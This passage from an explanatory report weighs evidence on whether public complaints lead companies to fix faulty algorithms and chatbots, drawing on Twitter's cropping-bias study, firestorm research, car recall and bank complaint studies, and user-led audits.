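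Twitter said it had tested the cropping system for bias before using it. After the complaints, its researchers ran a much larger test, described in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). They joined photographs of two celebrities from different groups, recorded which person the system focused on, and repeated this 10,000 times for each pair of groups.

The system favored white people over Black people, but by less than it favored women over men. Given a white woman and a Black man, it focused on the woman 63.5% of the time. Users had correctly identified a racial bias, but striking examples such as the McConnell test made the bias look more consistent than it was.

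The evidence was weaker for another claim, made by some users, that the system cropped pictures of women to show their bodies instead of their heads. Yee and colleagues tested 100 photographs of women and 100 of men and found that the crop missed the head in at most three of each, usually because of something like a number on a sports jersey. They called this analysis preliminary, and they were Twitter employees assessing their own company's product.

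Even a careful test by a user could mislead. One person ran 92 trials with faces on a plain white background and found that the system favored Black people. Yee and colleagues suspect that the system favored faces that contrasted with their background, which would be darker faces on white and lighter faces on the dark backgrounds common in ordinary photographs.

### When a complaint spreads

Marketing researchers call criticism of a company an "online firestorm" when it quickly wins substantial support from other customers (Herhausen, Ludwig and colleagues, 2022, *Detecting, Preventing, and Mitigating Online Firestorms in Brand Communities*). Any negative post could start one, but Herhausen and colleagues note that not every post does.

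The course notes *Negative Virality* list three influences: how strong the emotion in the post is, how closely the writer is connected to other community members, and how well the writing matches the community's style. The list doesn't include the seriousness of the fault, although a serious fault may well make people angrier.

In *How to Extinguish an Online Brand Firestorm* (2019), Herhausen and colleagues say that not responding is the worst choice for companies, and suggest ways to tailor the response to the customer's message. A company could follow this advice and calm its customers without fixing a faulty chatbot. Other research in this field measures damage to the company's image. For example, Hansen, Kupfer and Hennig-Thurau studied how 78 firestorms affected people's perceptions and memories of the brands, according to the University of Hamburg's *New Publication in International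 Journal of Research in Marketing* (2018).

### Does publicity lead to car recalls?

Research on car recalls comes closer to addressing whether publicity makes companies fix faults. Two studies with the same lead author reached partly opposite conclusions.

Astvansh, Wang and Shi (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, followed 22 carmakers in the United States from June 2009 to December 2020. They counted a recall as voluntary if the safety regulator had not opened an investigation first. When news reports about the safety of a company's cars rose from one to nine a month, the number of cars it voluntarily recalled the next month rose by 75% of the average.

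A dangerous defect could cause both the news reports and the recall. To separate the effect of news coverage from that of the defect, Astvansh and colleagues used news about the conduct of rival carmakers, which should affect how much journalists write about a company but not whether its cars are defective. The effect of coverage on recalls appeared only for voluntary recalls, and only for serious defects, such as those that could cause a crash or fire. Articles that focused on profits and sales tended to be followed by fewer recalls, though the evidence for this was weaker.

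Astvansh and Wang (2024), in *The dynamic interdependencies among the negativity and the positivity in news*, examined the tone of 19,812 news articles and 164,944 tweets about 22 carmakers from 2009 to 2015. Companies recalled more cars in the month after tweets about their defects became more negative, but the association disappeared after that month. They recalled fewer cars when news articles became more negative.

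| Change in one month | Recalls the next month: Astvansh and colleagues | Recalls the next month: Astvansh and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| **More news reports** | More | Fewer |
| **More negative news** | Strengthened the effect of more reports | Fewer |
| **More tweets** | Fewer | No clear change |
| **More negative tweets** | Not measured | More |
| **More formal complaints** | No clear change | More |

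The studies covered different years, used different statistical methods and measured recalls differently, any of which could explain why their results differ. The 2022 study tried more directly to isolate the effect of news, whereas Astvansh and Wang describe their results as correlations. But the two studies found opposite relationships between the number of news reports and recalls, so neither is firm evidence that publicity speeds up repairs.

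Publicity may even delay recalls. *Before It's Too Late*, which combines a mathematical model of recall decisions with data from the car industry, found that a manufacturer is more likely to consider delaying a recall when media exposure would hurt sales more. Switching off a chatbot costs far less than recalling thousands of cars, but a company that fears headlines about a faulty AI might also prefer to fix it quietly.

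Complaints about banks seem to have more effect when a regulator is involved. *Are the voices of customers louder when they are seen?* found that after the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began publishing complaints about banks, banks with more complaints raised their mortgage approval rates compared with other banks in the same county. The change was larger at banks that had previously violated consumer law and in states with stronger enforcement.

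Published complaints can also lead other customers to leave. Jou, Kleymenova and colleagues (2025), in *Disciplining Banks through Disclosure*, found that banks under the bureau's supervision lost uninsured deposits after complaints and responded by offering higher interest rates. Uninsured depositors could lose money if the bank failed, so they have good reason to watch for signs of trouble. A shop's customers, by contrast, usually have no public list of complaints about its chatbot.

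### What the public catches

The main argument for relying on the public is that users find faults nobody thought to test for. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent months looking for racial and gender bias in a system that wrote captions for images. After release, the team learned from users that the system labeled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) cites behavioral studies of how users, alone and together, find harmful behavior that expert audits fail to detect. Users can do this because they bring backgrounds and circumstances that a test team lacks. They don't need technical knowledge, and most of the small business owners who investigated the review site Yelp had none.

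This evidence shows that the public catches some faults that companies miss, but not how many faults the public misses. Shen and colleagues started with well-known cases and searched news and social media for more, so their sample could not include faults that no user noticed. Some of the faults the public caught, such as the DPD chatbot's swearing, were predictable.

Another argument is that a company can choose its own measurements, but not what its customers object to. Fullpath could point to sales leads as proof that its chatbot worked, and OpenAI could point to thumbs-up ratings. Yee and colleagues make a related point about Twitter's image-cropping system. They mainly measured fairness by whether the system focused on different groups equally often, but they argued that equal rates would not be enough, because users would still have no say in how Twitter cropped their pictures. They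 recommended replacing the system with one that gave users more control.

Companies can still ignore complaints. The airlines left more than half of them unanswered, and New York's mayor kept MyCity online after detailed criticism. Yelp faced almost 700 lawsuits over claims that it hid good reviews of businesses that refused to advertise, and none succeeded. Criticism is harder to dismiss when outsiders can reproduce the fault, as Twitter's users did.

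### Late, selective and sometimes wrong

The number of customers a fault affects before the company responds depends on how many of them recognize it and complain. Suppose that 1% of customers who receive a wrong answer complain about it publicly, and that the company answers 46% of complaints, as the airlines did. On average, about 217 customers will have received the wrong answer by the time the company replies to one of them. If the company notices only complaints that other people share, and they share 5% of them, the average rises to about 2,000.

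A reviewer who reads a random 2% of chats would find the fault after an average of 50 bad chats, or 100 if the reviewer misses it in half the bad chats they read. On these assumptions, the reviewer is faster than the public. But if the answer is so absurd that 10% of customers complain, the company would reply to a complaint after about 22 customers had received the answer, before the reviewer found the fault. The complaint rates are only illustrative.

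A public warning can also come long before a company acts on it. In January 2019 a Twitter user pointed out that the cropping system had cut two women's heads out of a picture but kept two men's. Few people joined in, and the complaint had little effect. The complaints about race that changed Twitter's plans came 20 months later. The two people who started the discussions had similar numbers of followers, so popularity alone doesn't explain the difference. Shen and colleagues suggest the later complaint spread because users could easily make their own versions of the test, or because of the attention to racial justice in 2020, but they consider the question open.

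Critics of relying on the public also say that companies listen to the well connected. Having more followers gave airline customers only a modest advantage, but that study looked only at what happened after they complained. Technical knowledge and contacts may matter more in getting a complaint noticed. In nine of Shen and colleagues' 15 cases, a researcher, a programmer or a technology entrepreneur started the investigation. Similarly, the best-known posts about the Chevrolet and Virgin Money chatbots came from people who worked in technology or commented on it. News searches are more likely to turn up such people, so these counts may understate how many investigations ordinary customers start.

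Less evidence supports the claim that the public prefers funny faults to harmful ones. The $1 Tahoe fits the claim, as do the headlines about the "mother" of Woolworths' Olive, which drew more attention than the assistant's wrong prices. The finding that emotion helps complaints spread fits too, but anger is also an emotion, and Sharon Maxwell's complaint about Tessa spread because the advice was dangerous. To test the claim, researchers would need to compare how far funny and harmful faults spread, including faults that got no attention. None of the studies of airlines, algorithms or recalls did this.

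Attention is also a poor guide to whether a complaint is true. Yelp's critics got wide publicity but never proved the bias they alleged. Users of the travel site Booking.com noticed that even the worst possible ratings gave a hotel a score of 2.5 out of 10. A researcher confirmed this, but the case got little publicity. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum score to 1. Shen and colleagues think Yelp's critics may have attracted more notice because their livelihoods were at stake and they could organize on the site's own forums, while Booking.com's users could communicate only through hotel reviews.

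Two cases are too few to estimate a rate of false alarms. Google's complaints about faked screenshots don't provide one either, because Google never published a count. Pranks create a different problem because the fault is real, but the number of reports makes it seem more important than it is. The first few people to trick the Chevrolet chatbot exposed its weakness, so Fullpath learned nothing new from most of the roughly 3,000 attempts it counted.
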